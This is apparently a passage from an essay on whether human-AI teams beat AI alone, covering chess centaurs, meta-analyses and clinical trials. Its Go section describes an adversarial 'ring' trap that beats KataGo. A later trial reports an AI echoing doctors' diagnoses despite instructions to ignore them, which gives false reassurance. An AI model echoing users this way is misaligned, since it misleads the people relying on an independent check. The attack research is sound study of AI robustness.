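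Private information is also a weak reason to expect people to remain useful, since they can often pass it on. If the clinician can type "he broke his leg on Tuesday" into the system, the AI can make the prediction itself. Similarly, the landlord explained that he wanted to keep his garage, and the AI drafted the lease. A person's judgment is harder to replace when she can't easily describe what she noticed, or doesn't realise that the AI lacks it. But in such cases she may also find it hard to tell whether she has noticed something important, like the broken leg, or just has a vague feeling that something is off.

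### Confidence is not enough

A person and an AI may be able to solve this problem by stating how sure they are, which helped in the experiment with distorted photographs. On the noisiest images, a statistical combination of one person's label and one network's label was right 63.6% of the time. Adding the person's three-level confidence rating raised this to 68.6%, and adding the network's confidence as well raised it to 72.2%.

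But a rule such as "follow whoever is more confident" can also be less accurate than either party alone, even when both are calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the cases to which they give an 80% probability turn out positive. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that this can happen with any fixed rule that turns two calibrated probabilities into a yes or no, unless the rule essentially always follows the same party.

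A new batch of 100 claims shows how this can happen. The examiner and the AI each estimate the probability of fraud:

| Examiner's estimate | AI's estimate | Claims | Actual frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 |
| 80% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 80% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 |

The examiner and the AI are both calibrated. The examiner gives 50 claims an 80% chance of being fraudulent, and 40 of them are. The examiner gives the other 50 a 40% chance, and 20 of them are. The AI's estimates split the same way, but the two disagree on 20 claims, none of which is fraudulent. Alone, each would classify 70 of the 100 claims correctly. If the insurer follows whichever is more confident, it calls all 20 disputed claims fraudulent and classifies only 60 correctly. Averaging the two estimates gives the same result.

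An estimate of 80% is accurate over all the claims that receive it, but here it is badly wrong for the claims on which the other party has doubts. Neither party can discover this from its own record. An insurer that kept a joint record would learn that the disputed claims are not fraudulent. It could then get all 20 of them right and score 80. With the same people, AI and estimates, the team would go from 10 points below its members to 10 points above them.

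Peng and colleagues identify two conditions behind successful ways of combining judgments. The first is that errors are independent. If jurors are each right more often than not and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote is more likely to be right than a single juror, but we can't assume that a person's errors are unrelated to an AI's. The second is learning from joint data, as the insurer could. This is more promising for human-AI teams, although a new model may behave differently and make the old data misleading.

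The theorem also has an exception for certainty. If a calibrated person is completely sure, no further information can make following her a mistake. One party could therefore make the decisions while the other steps in only to correct obvious errors, which is roughly what the clinician does about the broken leg. But the exception is very narrow. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because such judgments might be much less reliable in the cases where the AI disagrees.

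This result concerns what a team can guarantee, so it doesn't imply that most teams fail. It also covers only teams that combine two probabilities, whereas real colleagues can look at the claim again or ask why the other one is worried. But it is the most direct response to the argument that a person can always accept the AI's answer. In this setting, accepting every answer is safe because the team gives up the chance to do better than the AI. Apart from cases of complete certainty, any way of combining the two estimates that could beat the AI could also do worse than both the person and the AI.

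### Does any of the $1,000 go to a person?

A commenter on *Cyborg Periods* proposed a test with a $1,000 budget. Moving a dollar of that budget to a person can make the result worse, because it leaves the AI with less computing power and the person's input may be noisy.

Suppose $1,000 of computing lets the insurer's AI check every claim repeatedly and get 85 right. Spending $600 on computing and $400 on the examiner gets 88 right, so she is worth hiring. Then computing becomes cheaper, and the AI alone gets 90 right with the full budget, while the mixed plan gets 89. Of these two plans, the insurer should now choose the one without the examiner, even though she is as skilled as before and could still correct some of the AI's mistakes. But the insurer might find a better split, such as paying her $50 to look only at claims on which repeated AI checks disagree.

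Adding her has drawbacks besides her fee. Ferrario and colleagues list mental effort, slower decisions, training and monitoring, and criticize the standard yes-or-no measure of complementarity for ignoring them all. By that measure, gaining one claim after a week of discussion is as much a success as gaining ten in an hour.

The experiment with photographs comes close to a budget test, because Steyvers and colleagues didn't compare their human-AI pairs with a single network. They required each to beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks. In their model, each classifier has a strength, which is roughly how far its score for the correct label stands above its scores for the wrong ones, relative to the noise. If a person has strength *h*, a network has strength *m*, and their correlation is *ρ*, the strength *R* of the best combination is given by:

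R² = (h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²)

If a network has a strength of 2, adding an equally strong network with a correlation of 0.7 raises the combined strength to 2.17. Adding an equally strong person instead, with a correlation of 0.4, raises it to 2.39. A person half as strong, with the same correlation, raises it only to 2.01, so the second network would be the better choice. To be the better choice herself, she would need a strength of about 1.6. A person can therefore be somewhat less accurate than the AI, but not much less, and still be the better addition. Steyvers and colleagues likewise found that human-AI pairs did better only within a fairly narrow band of differences in accuracy.

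Adding more AI also has limits. If every pair of networks has a correlation of 0.7, then under the same model their combined strength approaches 2.39 as more networks are added, but never exceeds it. One network and one equally good person reach that strength together. People are therefore most valuable when additional AI systems keep making the same mistakes. A company could reduce that advantage by building AI systems that differ more from each other.

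All of this assumes that a statistical model combines the two judgments as well as possible. A person who makes the final decision may do worse, as the radiologists did. The comparison also gives each side one extra classifier, but a company might be able to run an AI system thousands of times for the price of an hour of an expert's time.

The commenter suggests looking at how businesses already divide their money, such as how much quantitative trading firms spend on expert analysts and on AI tools. If the analysts' share fell, that would be some evidence that they were adding less, but the firms could also be using more computing while their analysts remained just as valuable.

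## What happened to human-computer teams in chess and Go?

Chess has an unusually long record of people working with machines that play better than they do. In May 1997, IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue, which evaluated 200 million possible moves per second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) describes how he then pursued the idea that a person and a computer playing as partners might produce better chess than anyone had seen before.

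Kasparov first tried this in June 1998 in León, Spain, against Veselin Topalov, another leading grandmaster. Each player had an hour per game and a PC with a chess program. The match ended 3–3. Kasparov called the format "advanced chess". León held similar events for elite players until 2002, while amateurs played in their own online events without prize money. Ozymandias (2019), a forum user who wrote a history of these events, thinks the amateurs had no incentive to show how good they were.

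That changed in 2005 with the first of eight "freestyle" tournaments, which offered prizes and allowed any kind of help. *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (ChessBase, 2005) reports that the winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, rated 1685 and 1398. Some of their opponents were grandmasters rated about 1,000 points higher, a gap at which the weaker player would almost never win unaided. The amateurs used three ordinary computers and four chess programs, or "engines".

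Kasparov concluded that they had won through their skill in directing the computers. In a passage reprinted in Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess*, he ranks a weak player with a machine and a better process above both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a machine and an inferior process.

One tournament, with a final that ended 2.5–1.5, is weak evidence for that conclusion. It is also hard to separate the benefit of a good process from the benefit of consulting four engines. But this wasn't the only time an amateur won. Anson Williams won the seventh freestyle tournament in 2007, and a comment under Nastasio's *Talking modern correspondence chess* (2018) puts his own playing strength at only about 1600.

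### What the people did

In these teams, which players call "centaurs", the humans mostly decided what the engines should analyse and for how long. Nickel (2014), who directed a later tournament, reports in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* that they could help by managing the clock, exploring critical lines more deeply, comparing engines, choosing between moves that the engines rated as equal, and choosing openings in advance, sometimes to exploit a known weakness in an opponent's engine. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), considers comparing engines especially valuable, because a person who notices a disagreement can tell the engines to look at it more closely.

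A game from Nickel's tournament shows how much a human hint can help an engine. Erdogan Günes could have won by giving check with his queen, but several engines rated that move as a draw, and he settled for an even endgame. On a test computer, Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, took three minutes to find the check. If someone entered the check and the next three moves, it took about half a minute to rate his position as probably winning. A person who suspected that the check was strong could have avoided most of that search. Günes spent three and a half minutes on the move and, in Nickel's view, trusted the engines too much.

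*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) used simulations to study whether someone can tell which partner to follow. The partners were Maia, a program trained to imitate human players, and Leela, which learned entirely by playing itself. When they chose different moves, a third program, the manager, picked one. Each arrangement played 1,000 games against Stockfish, with a draw counted as half a win.

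When the partners were about equally strong, Maia scored 40% alone and Leela 35%. With a strong chess engine as manager, the team scored between 48% and 50%. The team scored 54% with a manager that had learned from game results which partner to follow in which positions, without anyone teaching it the rules of chess. This supports Kasparov's view that directing the players is a separate skill from playing well.

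But with much stronger versions of Leela, neither manager could improve on Leela alone. A manager that could simulate the rest of the game against the actual opponent still found moments when following Maia helped. Real managers don't have that information, so, like the radiologists with the knee scans, they can't tell when the weaker partner is right.

### Did the teams beat computers playing alone?

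Shoresh and Loewenstein write that centaurs consistently won the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008. "Consistently" may be slightly too strong, because Zorchamp, an entrant that used the chess supercomputer Hydra, won the second tournament. The results are also weak evidence, since they depend on who entered and what hardware they had.

Kenneth Regan, an expert on computer chess, compared the quality of the moves instead. His *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances from the eight tournaments with 849 by computers alone in the same years, each covering at least 100 moves. Regan analysed the games with Stockfish 4, an engine released in August 2013, and measured how often players chose the engine's top-ranked move. He also measured the average loss per move by the engine's evaluation, both raw and adjusted for how one-sided the position was.

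Freestyle teams had 42 of the top 50 performances and 85 of the top 100 on matching moves, but did slightly worse than the computers on both measures of error. The computers' lead on error came from one set of matches, in which they had two hours for the first 40 moves. Freestyle players had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game, plus a few seconds per move, so the comparison may partly reflect thinking time.

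I would put more weight on the errors than on the matches, because a team can choose a different move from Stockfish's that is just as good. Positions in games between human-computer teams also tend to offer fewer reasonable moves than positions in computer games, which makes the best move easier to match. Stockfish usually spent less than 20 seconds per move, which was less time than the players had taken, but Regan argues that it can still detect differences in overall quality. He switched to Stockfish because his previous study had used Rybka 3, and many of the teams had played with earlier versions of Rybka.

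The Freestyle Battle, the tournament that Nickel directed in 2014, gave a more direct comparison. Its 30 entrants could play each game as centaurs or let an engine play automatically. After 18 of the 29 rounds, the centaurs were ahead:

| Centaurs' opponent | Games | Won | Drawn | Lost | Centaurs' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptic, a private engine on powerful hardware | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |
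| All other engines | 66 | 20 | 37 | 9 | 58% |
| Total | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |

The centaurs moved first slightly more often, but their total would have fallen only to 54% or 55% if both sides had moved first equally often. Their lead could still be luck, since a split at least as uneven as 24 to 13 would happen about one time in ten if each decisive game were a coin toss. People had also prepared the opening books that the engines used, so the engines' results reflected some human work too.

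Three months before the tournament, Cowen had reported that some players thought people no longer added anything in 90-minute games but still helped when they had a day per move. Nickel's games lasted about 90 minutes, and his figures suggest that the players' view was slightly premature. In 2017, an engine finished first in the last large freestyle tournament, and the best centaur came third.

### Nearly every game is a draw

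Correspondence chess gives people far more time to help. Players can spend days on a move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines. If people still add something anywhere in chess, it should be here. But the recent world championship finals have produced almost nothing but draws:

- In the 32nd final, 119 of 136 games were drawn, according to a New York Times article excerpted in Slashdot's *Why Correspondence Chess Is Still Popular Among Elite Players* (2022).
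- The 33rd final ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and 10 wins. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, attributes all 10 wins to the sudden death of one player, the former champion A. S. Dronov. The ten opponents who gained those wins shared the title.
- In the 34th final, 54% of the games had finished by August 2026. Tani (2026), in the next *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, says every one was a draw.

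Results like these don't prove that the human players add nothing, though people often read them that way. The players might only be copying their engines' moves, but the draws would also occur if some players improved on their engines and their opponents could still defend well enough. Suppose the insurer tested its examiner on 100 claims so easy that the AI got them all right. The team couldn't score higher than the AI alone, so she would appear to contribute nothing even if she was very good at difficult claims.

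The finals also include only people working with computers, so even if one of them won every game, we wouldn't know whether an engine alone could have done the same. But the draws do show that a person adds little to the result of an ordinary game at this level. If the player's time costs anything, that is enough to give the engine supremacy by Cotra's measure, which is games won per dollar.

Chess organisers have tried to make wins more common. In one trial, Black couldn't castle on the king's side, but a draw counted as a win for Black. Nigel Robson, a correspondence grandmaster who took part, wrote in jefk's forum thread *The 100 pct draw problem in ICCF (top) correspondence chess* that the stronger players seemed likely to do better, though he had seen few results. Another event starts games from set openings like those used in engine competitions, and a participant quoted in *ICCF tries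 to value draws* (2025) expected almost no draws.

Chess960 shuffles the starting position, which makes prepared openings much less useful, but its results are hard to interpret. The winner of one final scored 7.5 out of 12, but players who ran out of time had significantly distorted the results (ICCF, 2026). A tournament that began in November 2025 instead divides the points for a draw unequally if one side finishes with more material. About 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments are now drawn, so the usual tiebreakers no longer work well (Nickel, 2025, *Not all draws are the same*). These experiments may show that some teams are better than others, but showing that people are the reason would also require entering an engine that plays alone.

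### Could a faster computer do the player's job?

Correspondence players have found moves that their engines missed. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd championship, describes several in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). In one game, the engines of the time rated castling highest because it kept an extra pawn, although the resulting endgame was a draw. Edwards found a rook move that led to a different endgame, which he won. The engines couldn't search far enough ahead to identify his move as better.

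In the championship, he spent 37 moves manoeuvring his pieces until his opponent advanced a particular pawn. He thought he could force it to advance again, but that would have taken more than 50 moves, and either player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. He tried another plan, and the game was still drawn.

Edwards writes that everything changed when engines began to use neural networks, and that long manoeuvres of this kind may be the main hope left for people. He won the title with only two wins, one of which came from a clerical error.

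Wolff Morrow, then ranked ninth among American correspondence players, went further in his 2018 interview with Nastasio, saying that copying an engine could earn a decent rating but wouldn't take anyone to the top. He forced his engine to examine moves it hadn't considered, kept notes on each type of move and searched opponents' past games for openings they handled badly. He also said that AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, would not beat him at correspondence chess, but a player who copied a good enough engine could also claim that they wouldn't lose.

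One reply is that more computing power could replace whatever these players add. In Günes's game, a hint cut Stockfish's search from three minutes to half a minute, so a computer about six times as fast might have made the hint unnecessary. Cryptic's results against the centaurs also support this, since it matched them on powerful hardware. However, 30 games are too few to separate the effect of the hardware from that of the engine.

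More computing can also replace some of the human skills. Houdini, another leading engine, took 80 minutes on the test computer to prefer the winning check, while Komodo took about seven. A program that ran both and investigated their disagreements could have found the move without a person. Cowen describes such a system in Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers*. It combines up to ten AI systems, each starting from AlphaZero and trained for a different strategy, and it played better than AlphaZero alone.

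Morrow's computer is evidence against this reply. He had used the same one since 2008, so he hadn't reached the national top ten by buying faster hardware. But if an old computer is enough to draw most games, a better one won't help much, and perhaps a better player won't either. A match between correspondence players and an unattended engine could settle the question, if the engine had an extra computing budget equal to the value of the players' time and the games started from positions in which a win is possible.

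### An amateur beats a superhuman Go program

Even an AI that plays far better than any person can make mistakes that people can recognise. The best example comes from Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

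The attacking program beat KataGo with a trap that would fail against a competent person, not by playing Go well. It lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it, and loses a large part of the board.

People could learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without computer help during play. Playing normally, he would have had almost no chance.

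KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions containing the trap. Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that a newly trained attacker still beat the updated program in 91% of games. New attackers also won 81% of games against a program the team had trained over repeated rounds against earlier attackers, and 78% against one with a different kind of neural network. Most of the reliable attacks were variations on the same ring.

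These results show that an AI can beat people in nearly every game and still make errors that a person could correct. Someone who knew about the trap could let KataGo choose every move until a ring was in danger, and step in only then. They would usually be right to overrule KataGo, so the team would do better than KataGo alone.

But these experiments didn't test such a team. The supervisor would also add very little in games where the opponent didn't aim for the trap. And a program found the weakness, so people may depend on other AI systems to learn where their corrections are needed. Once they know, they could also train a program to watch for rings.

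### Why other work is different

Chess and Go have fixed rules, and everything that matters is on the board. A person can't have information about the position that the computer lacks, like the clinician's knowledge of the broken leg. By contrast, an AI system that drafts a lease may be missing facts about the building or the tenant, and the law may have changed since the system was trained.

Games of chess and Go also end in results that nobody disputes, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from every win and loss. By contrast, a company may wait years to find out whether it hired the right manager, and may never learn how the other candidates would have done. Such slow and incomplete feedback gives AI systems less to learn from and makes it harder to tell whether the people working with them still help.

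Finally, chess players don't have to choose their goal, unlike the landlord who preferred a reliable tenant to a high rent. For these reasons, people may remain useful for longer in other work than they did in chess. But correspondence players can spend several days on a move, and few employers would pay an expert to think that long about each decision.

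## What do controlled experiments show about human-AI teams?

In experiments, people usually do better with AI than without it, but the team usually does worse than its better member would alone. *AutoAnalysis*, the October 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, found this pattern for generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. Their 2024 review found the same pattern for mostly older kinds of AI.

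Both reviews are meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. They use Hedges' g to put test scores, error rates and working times on one scale. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. Suppose unaided insurance examiners average 70 correct claims out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10. A g of 0.53 would mean that examiners with AI average about 75, which is better than roughly 70% of the unaided examiners. If the AI alone averaged 80 with the same standard deviation, a g of −0.35 would mean that the team averages between 76 and 77.

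| Comparison | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Team against the better of person and AI | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show how precise each average is. The intervals overlap in both rows, so the reviews don't show that synergy has become rarer or more common.

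The 2024 review took both of its averages from the same 370 results. In the 2026 review, the average gain over people comes from 1,955 results in 451 experiments, while the average shortfall against the AI comes from 171 results in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone. Those 54 experiments may involve different tasks from the rest, so the two averages may not describe the same kind of team.

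The shortfall doesn't depend on a few extreme results. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed the 8 most unusual of the 54 experiments, it shrank from −0.35 to −0.20 but remained clearly below zero. If journals favored studies in which teams succeeded, the true shortfall would be larger. The gain over unaided people is less certain, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can mean that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished.

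AI agents did nearly all the work for the 2026 review. They screened 15,495 records, chose which papers to include and extracted the numbers. An agent from another company's model family rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the final decisions to include a paper, and it found no wrong numbers. The researchers' own checks were equally small. But the 2026 review reached the same result as the 2024 review, which was done conventionally and covered almost entirely different experiments. Errors by the agents are unlikely to have produced that match.

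### Which teams did better

These averages are a poor guide to any particular team. In the 2026 review, about 94% of the variation in the synergy results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. Both reviews therefore looked for features of the experiments that were associated with better or worse results.

In the 2024 review, the most important factor was whether people or the AI did better alone. Teams beat both by an average of 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. The seven clinical studies described earlier showed the same pattern, with synergy only where the clinicians were more accurate than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, though they didn't test this.

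The −0.54 is more informative than the overall average for the question about AGI, since AGI is supposed to outperform people. But in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the figure describes people who can overrule a stronger AI. It is weak evidence about people who advise an AI that makes the final decision, or who do a separate part of the work.

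People also gain most from AI when it is better than they are. In the 2024 review, teams with a stronger AI beat unaided people by 0.74 but did worse than the AI alone. So when an experiment reports a large benefit from using AI, the AI may well have scored higher without the person.

In the 2026 review, teams beat unaided people by a wide margin when the AI was the stronger member, but not when the person was. When the person is stronger, a team that beats the person alone also beats the AI alone, so this result bears on the +0.46 from 2024, which may not carry over to generative AI.

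Creative work looked more promising in 2024. Teams fell short of their better member by 0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of answers, but beat that member by 0.19 when people wrote or made something. That gain rested on 34 results and could have been chance. Vaccaro and colleagues recommended studying generative AI because they thought people could supply the idea for a picture or a document while the AI filled in the routine parts. The 2026 review did study generative AI, and its average is still negative.

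Dividing the work may help more. An examiner who handles only the handwritten claims can't override the AI's correct answers on the typed ones. Only 3 of the experiments in the 2024 review assigned separate subtasks in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily have been due to chance. In the 2026 review, teams that divided the work showed more synergy (p = 0.031, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time). But the review examined many features without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so one or two such results would be expected even if none of the features mattered. Experiments that divide the work may also differ from the rest in other ways.

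In the 2024 review, explanations from the AI made no measurable difference. In the 2026 review, people improved more over working alone when the AI gave explanations, but the review reports no corresponding improvement in synergy.

### Doctors who scored below their chatbot

Medicine is the best-studied case, and several of its trials used the same patients and scoring, so their results can be compared. The first of these, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), ran in late 2023. It randomly assigned 50 American doctors to diagnose written cases either with GPT-4 and their usual reference works or with the reference works alone.

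Each doctor had an hour for up to six cases. The cases came from real patients but were unpublished, so GPT-4 couldn't have seen them in training. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps, such as further tests. Other doctors marked the answers without knowing who had written them.

The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so a doctor who copied its answers would have gained far more than the doctors who consulted it did.

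These figures are imprecise. The estimated benefit of having GPT-4 was 2 points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. The literature review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that this rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The AI's score is based on 18 answers, three for each of six cases. It scored an estimated 16 points higher than the doctors without AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30.

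The scoring may also have favoured the AI. Only 4 of the 19 points for each case were for the final diagnosis and next steps, and most of the rest were for setting out evidence. The doctors with GPT-4 spent a median of under nine minutes on a case, and some may have lost points by writing too little rather than by misjudging the patient. On the final diagnosis alone, the doctors with GPT-4 seemed to do somewhat better than those without it, though the trial was too small to be sure.

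The trial didn't establish why the doctors gained so little. Possible reasons include badly worded questions to the chatbot, attachment to a first diagnosis, and a tendency to dismiss correct suggestions that contradicted it. Training might quickly fix the first problem, since 14 of the 50 doctors had used a chatbot at most once, and the researchers had carefully refined the instructions they gave GPT-4 when it worked alone. Experience with chatbots might not fix the other two, which are failures to recognise when the AI is right.

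### Doctors who matched it

*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* reports a follow-up trial that asked 92 doctors to decide how to manage patients rather than diagnose them. Management questions often have several reasonable answers. A doctor who finds a two-centimetre lump in a patient's lung might order a biopsy immediately if the patient is unlikely to come back, or a scan if the patient wants to avoid an invasive procedure.

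The doctors worked through up to five cases in an hour. They received the information in stages and couldn't go back to change earlier answers. Doctors with GPT-4 averaged 43.0%, those without it 35.7%, and GPT-4 alone 43.7%. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the same study, explains that the marking schemes gave points for every answer an expert panel considered reasonable, so nobody was likely to collect most of the points. The low scores therefore don't mean that the care was poor.

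This time the doctors clearly benefited from the AI. Part of the gain came from writing more, since longer answers tended to score higher and wrong answers lost no points. Adjusting for length reduced the benefit from 6.5 points to 3.7. A separate check for harmful advice found little difference between the two groups of doctors.

But the doctors added nothing measurable to GPT-4. The team scored an estimated 0.9 points lower than the AI alone, with an interval from 9.0 points lower to 7.2 points higher, so the doctors might have made its answers noticeably better or noticeably worse. This comparison doesn't count the doctors' time. Doctors with GPT-4 spent over 13 minutes on each case, about two minutes more than doctors without it.

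Doctors also needed a smaller improvement to match GPT-4 in this trial, because its lead over unaided doctors was about 7 points, compared with 16 in the first. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* adds that differences in the task, the information available, the scoring and the way doctors used the chatbot could also explain the trials' different results. The follow-up therefore doesn't show that doctors had learned to use AI well.

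### Letting the AI go first

A third trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a better way of working together would help. It used the six cases and the marking scheme from the first trial. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 doctors worked with a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The doctor and the AI each analysed the case. The AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed, criticised each proposed diagnosis and invited the doctor to discuss it.

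The researchers showed 27 of the 70 doctors the AI's analysis before they answered, and these doctors averaged 85%. The other 43 answered first and averaged 75%, which served as the score for doctors without AI. They then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers, which raised their average to 82%.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 2023 (50 doctors) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
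| Patient management, 2023–24 (92 doctors) | 36% | 43% | 44% |
| Diagnosis, 2024–25 (70 doctors) | 75% | 85% if the AI went first, 82% if it went second | 87% |

*The first row gives medians and the others give averages. In the third trial, the AI's median score was 89.5%.*

On the same cases, doctors without AI and the AI alone scored about the same as in the first trial a year earlier, but doctors with AI had closed most of the gap with the AI alone. Everett and colleagues credit the design of the collaboration, which is plausible, but some of the improvement might have occurred without the special instructions. No group in their trial used an ordinary chatbot, their doctors had more experience with such tools than those in the first trial, and different people marked the answers.

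Overall scores differed by 3 points depending on whether doctors saw the AI's analysis first or second, and the trial was designed to detect differences of about 10. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the analysis first scored about 9 points higher. This fits the knee MRI study, in which radiologists who had already committed to a diagnosis mostly kept it when the AI disagreed.

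Another drawback of letting the doctor go first was that her answers influenced the AI, even though it had been instructed to ignore them. An AI that repeats the doctor's ideas gives her false reassurance. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI listed all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received her answers, and 3% of the time when it hadn't.

Everett and colleagues also saw how doctors who answered first changed their answers after consulting the AI. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Some of the 12 declines may reflect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong, though doctors can also make bad revisions for other reasons. Consulting the AI helped the doctors more than four times as often as it hurt them, but this comparison can't show whether adding a doctor improved on the AI's performance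 alone.

The AI alone had the highest average overall score, although its lead over the teams was small enough that it could be due to chance. The AI might have scored slightly higher under fairer marking, because it proposed seven next steps without ranking them and the markers counted only the first three.

The researchers still hope for teams that beat both members, and they point to work by Wilder and colleagues on finding breast cancer in tissue samples. Wilder's group trained a model to be most accurate where pathologists were weakest, and to learn when to consult them. In the three trials above, by contrast, the doctor and the AI each attempted the entire case, and the doctor then decided what to keep.

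### A newer model, without a doctor

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Science, April 2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Their most realistic experiment used the records of 76 patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. The model and two experienced doctors separately listed possible diagnoses at three stages of each patient's visit. Two other doctors rated the lists and could rarely tell which came from the AI. The table shows how often a list contained the correct diagnosis or one very close to it.

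| Stage | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| Seen by an emergency doctor | 72% | 62% | 53% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 82% | 79% | 70% |

The AI's lead was largest when patients first arrived and their records contained little more than basic measurements and a few sentences from a nurse. By the time they were admitted, it led the first doctor by only two patients out of 76.

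No doctor worked with o1, so the study didn't test whether one would have improved its diagnoses. For patients at arrival, o1 identified 51 of the 76 diagnoses and the first doctor identified 42. The doctor might have been right about none of the 25 patients o1 got wrong, or about all of them, so these totals don't show how many of o1's errors she could have corrected. Medical Brief's *AI beats doctors in Harvard emergency triage diagnosis trial* quotes Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, who complained that the study doesn't show which patients the AI was worse at diagnosing. A hospital would need that information to decide where a doctor should check the AI's work.

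Brodeur and colleagues also gave the cases from the first two trials to an early version of o1, released in September 2024. It scored a median of 97% on the diagnostic cases, compared with 92% for GPT-4. On the management cases, doctors using GPT-4 scored about the same as GPT-4 alone (41% and 42%), while o1 alone scored 89%.

The comparison is between a new model and doctors using an old one, so it doesn't show that doctors had fallen far behind AI as partners. Doctors with o1 would presumably have scored much higher too, if only by accepting its answers. The harder test for AGI is to compare the AI alone with a team using the same AI. Different people had also marked the earlier answers, and the marking schemes still rewarded completeness without penalising errors.

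The average scores also don't show how often the AI made the most dangerous mistakes. In another set of cases, Brodeur and colleagues counted how many of the diagnoses a doctor must not miss were in each list. The early version of o1 included a median of 92% of them, not significantly more than GPT-4 or the doctors. None of these trials measured whether a doctor working with the AI would catch the diagnoses it left out.

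### Limits of these experiments

**The "AI alone" had more human help than the name suggests.** In the trials with written cases, someone had already examined the patient, ordered the tests and chosen which findings to include. In the Boston experiment, the AI read notes written by nurses and doctors, and its diagnoses improved as the hospital staff added to the record. The experiment tested the AI on one step in the patient's care. In expert reactions collected by the Science Media Centre, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey similarly said that the task was to offer a second opinion rather than to make decisions in real time.

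Using cases written up by doctors makes the AI's score a worse measure of how well it could run a department, but not of how well it diagnoses. If a doctor can't improve the AI's diagnosis of a written case, that result holds even though another doctor wrote the case up. People could still be needed to examine patients even if they add nothing to the interpretation of the results.

**Few experiments test the AI alone, and those that do collect few answers from it.** The AI's scores in the three trials came from 18, 25 and 30 answers. Doctors gave many more, but uncertainty about the AI's scores still left wide intervals around the comparisons. Finding no significant difference between a team and its AI therefore doesn't show that they are equally good. The trials also didn't test an AI given extra computing worth the doctor's pay, which is the budget comparison an employer would want.

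**The participants had little practice.** Only about a quarter of the doctors in the three trials were using AI chatbots every week when they took part, and each session lasted an hour. With months of regular use, doctors might learn which of the AI's answers to distrust, but they might also check its answers less carefully or lose some of their own skill. Short experiments can't show which effect would be larger, and neither meta-analysis covers enough long-term evidence to settle the question.

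**The tasks are short and somebody knows the answer.** Researchers need such tasks to score the results, but they leave out work in which people have to find the problem, gather the facts or wait years for the outcome. The simulation study *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on doctors and language models uses fixed written cases, whereas in a real consultation the doctor is still deciding what to ask. In its own trial, doctors received spoken suggestions during simulated appointments, which is closer to practice but did not involve real patients. The experiments are even less like projects that last months, in which an early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

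**The models tested are old by the time the results appear.** The trial published in 2026 used GPT-4, and the Science study used models from 2024. *AutoAnalysis* accepts only peer-reviewed papers, which adds to the delay. The agents that read those papers ran on GPT-6 Astra, a far more capable model than the ones the doctors used.

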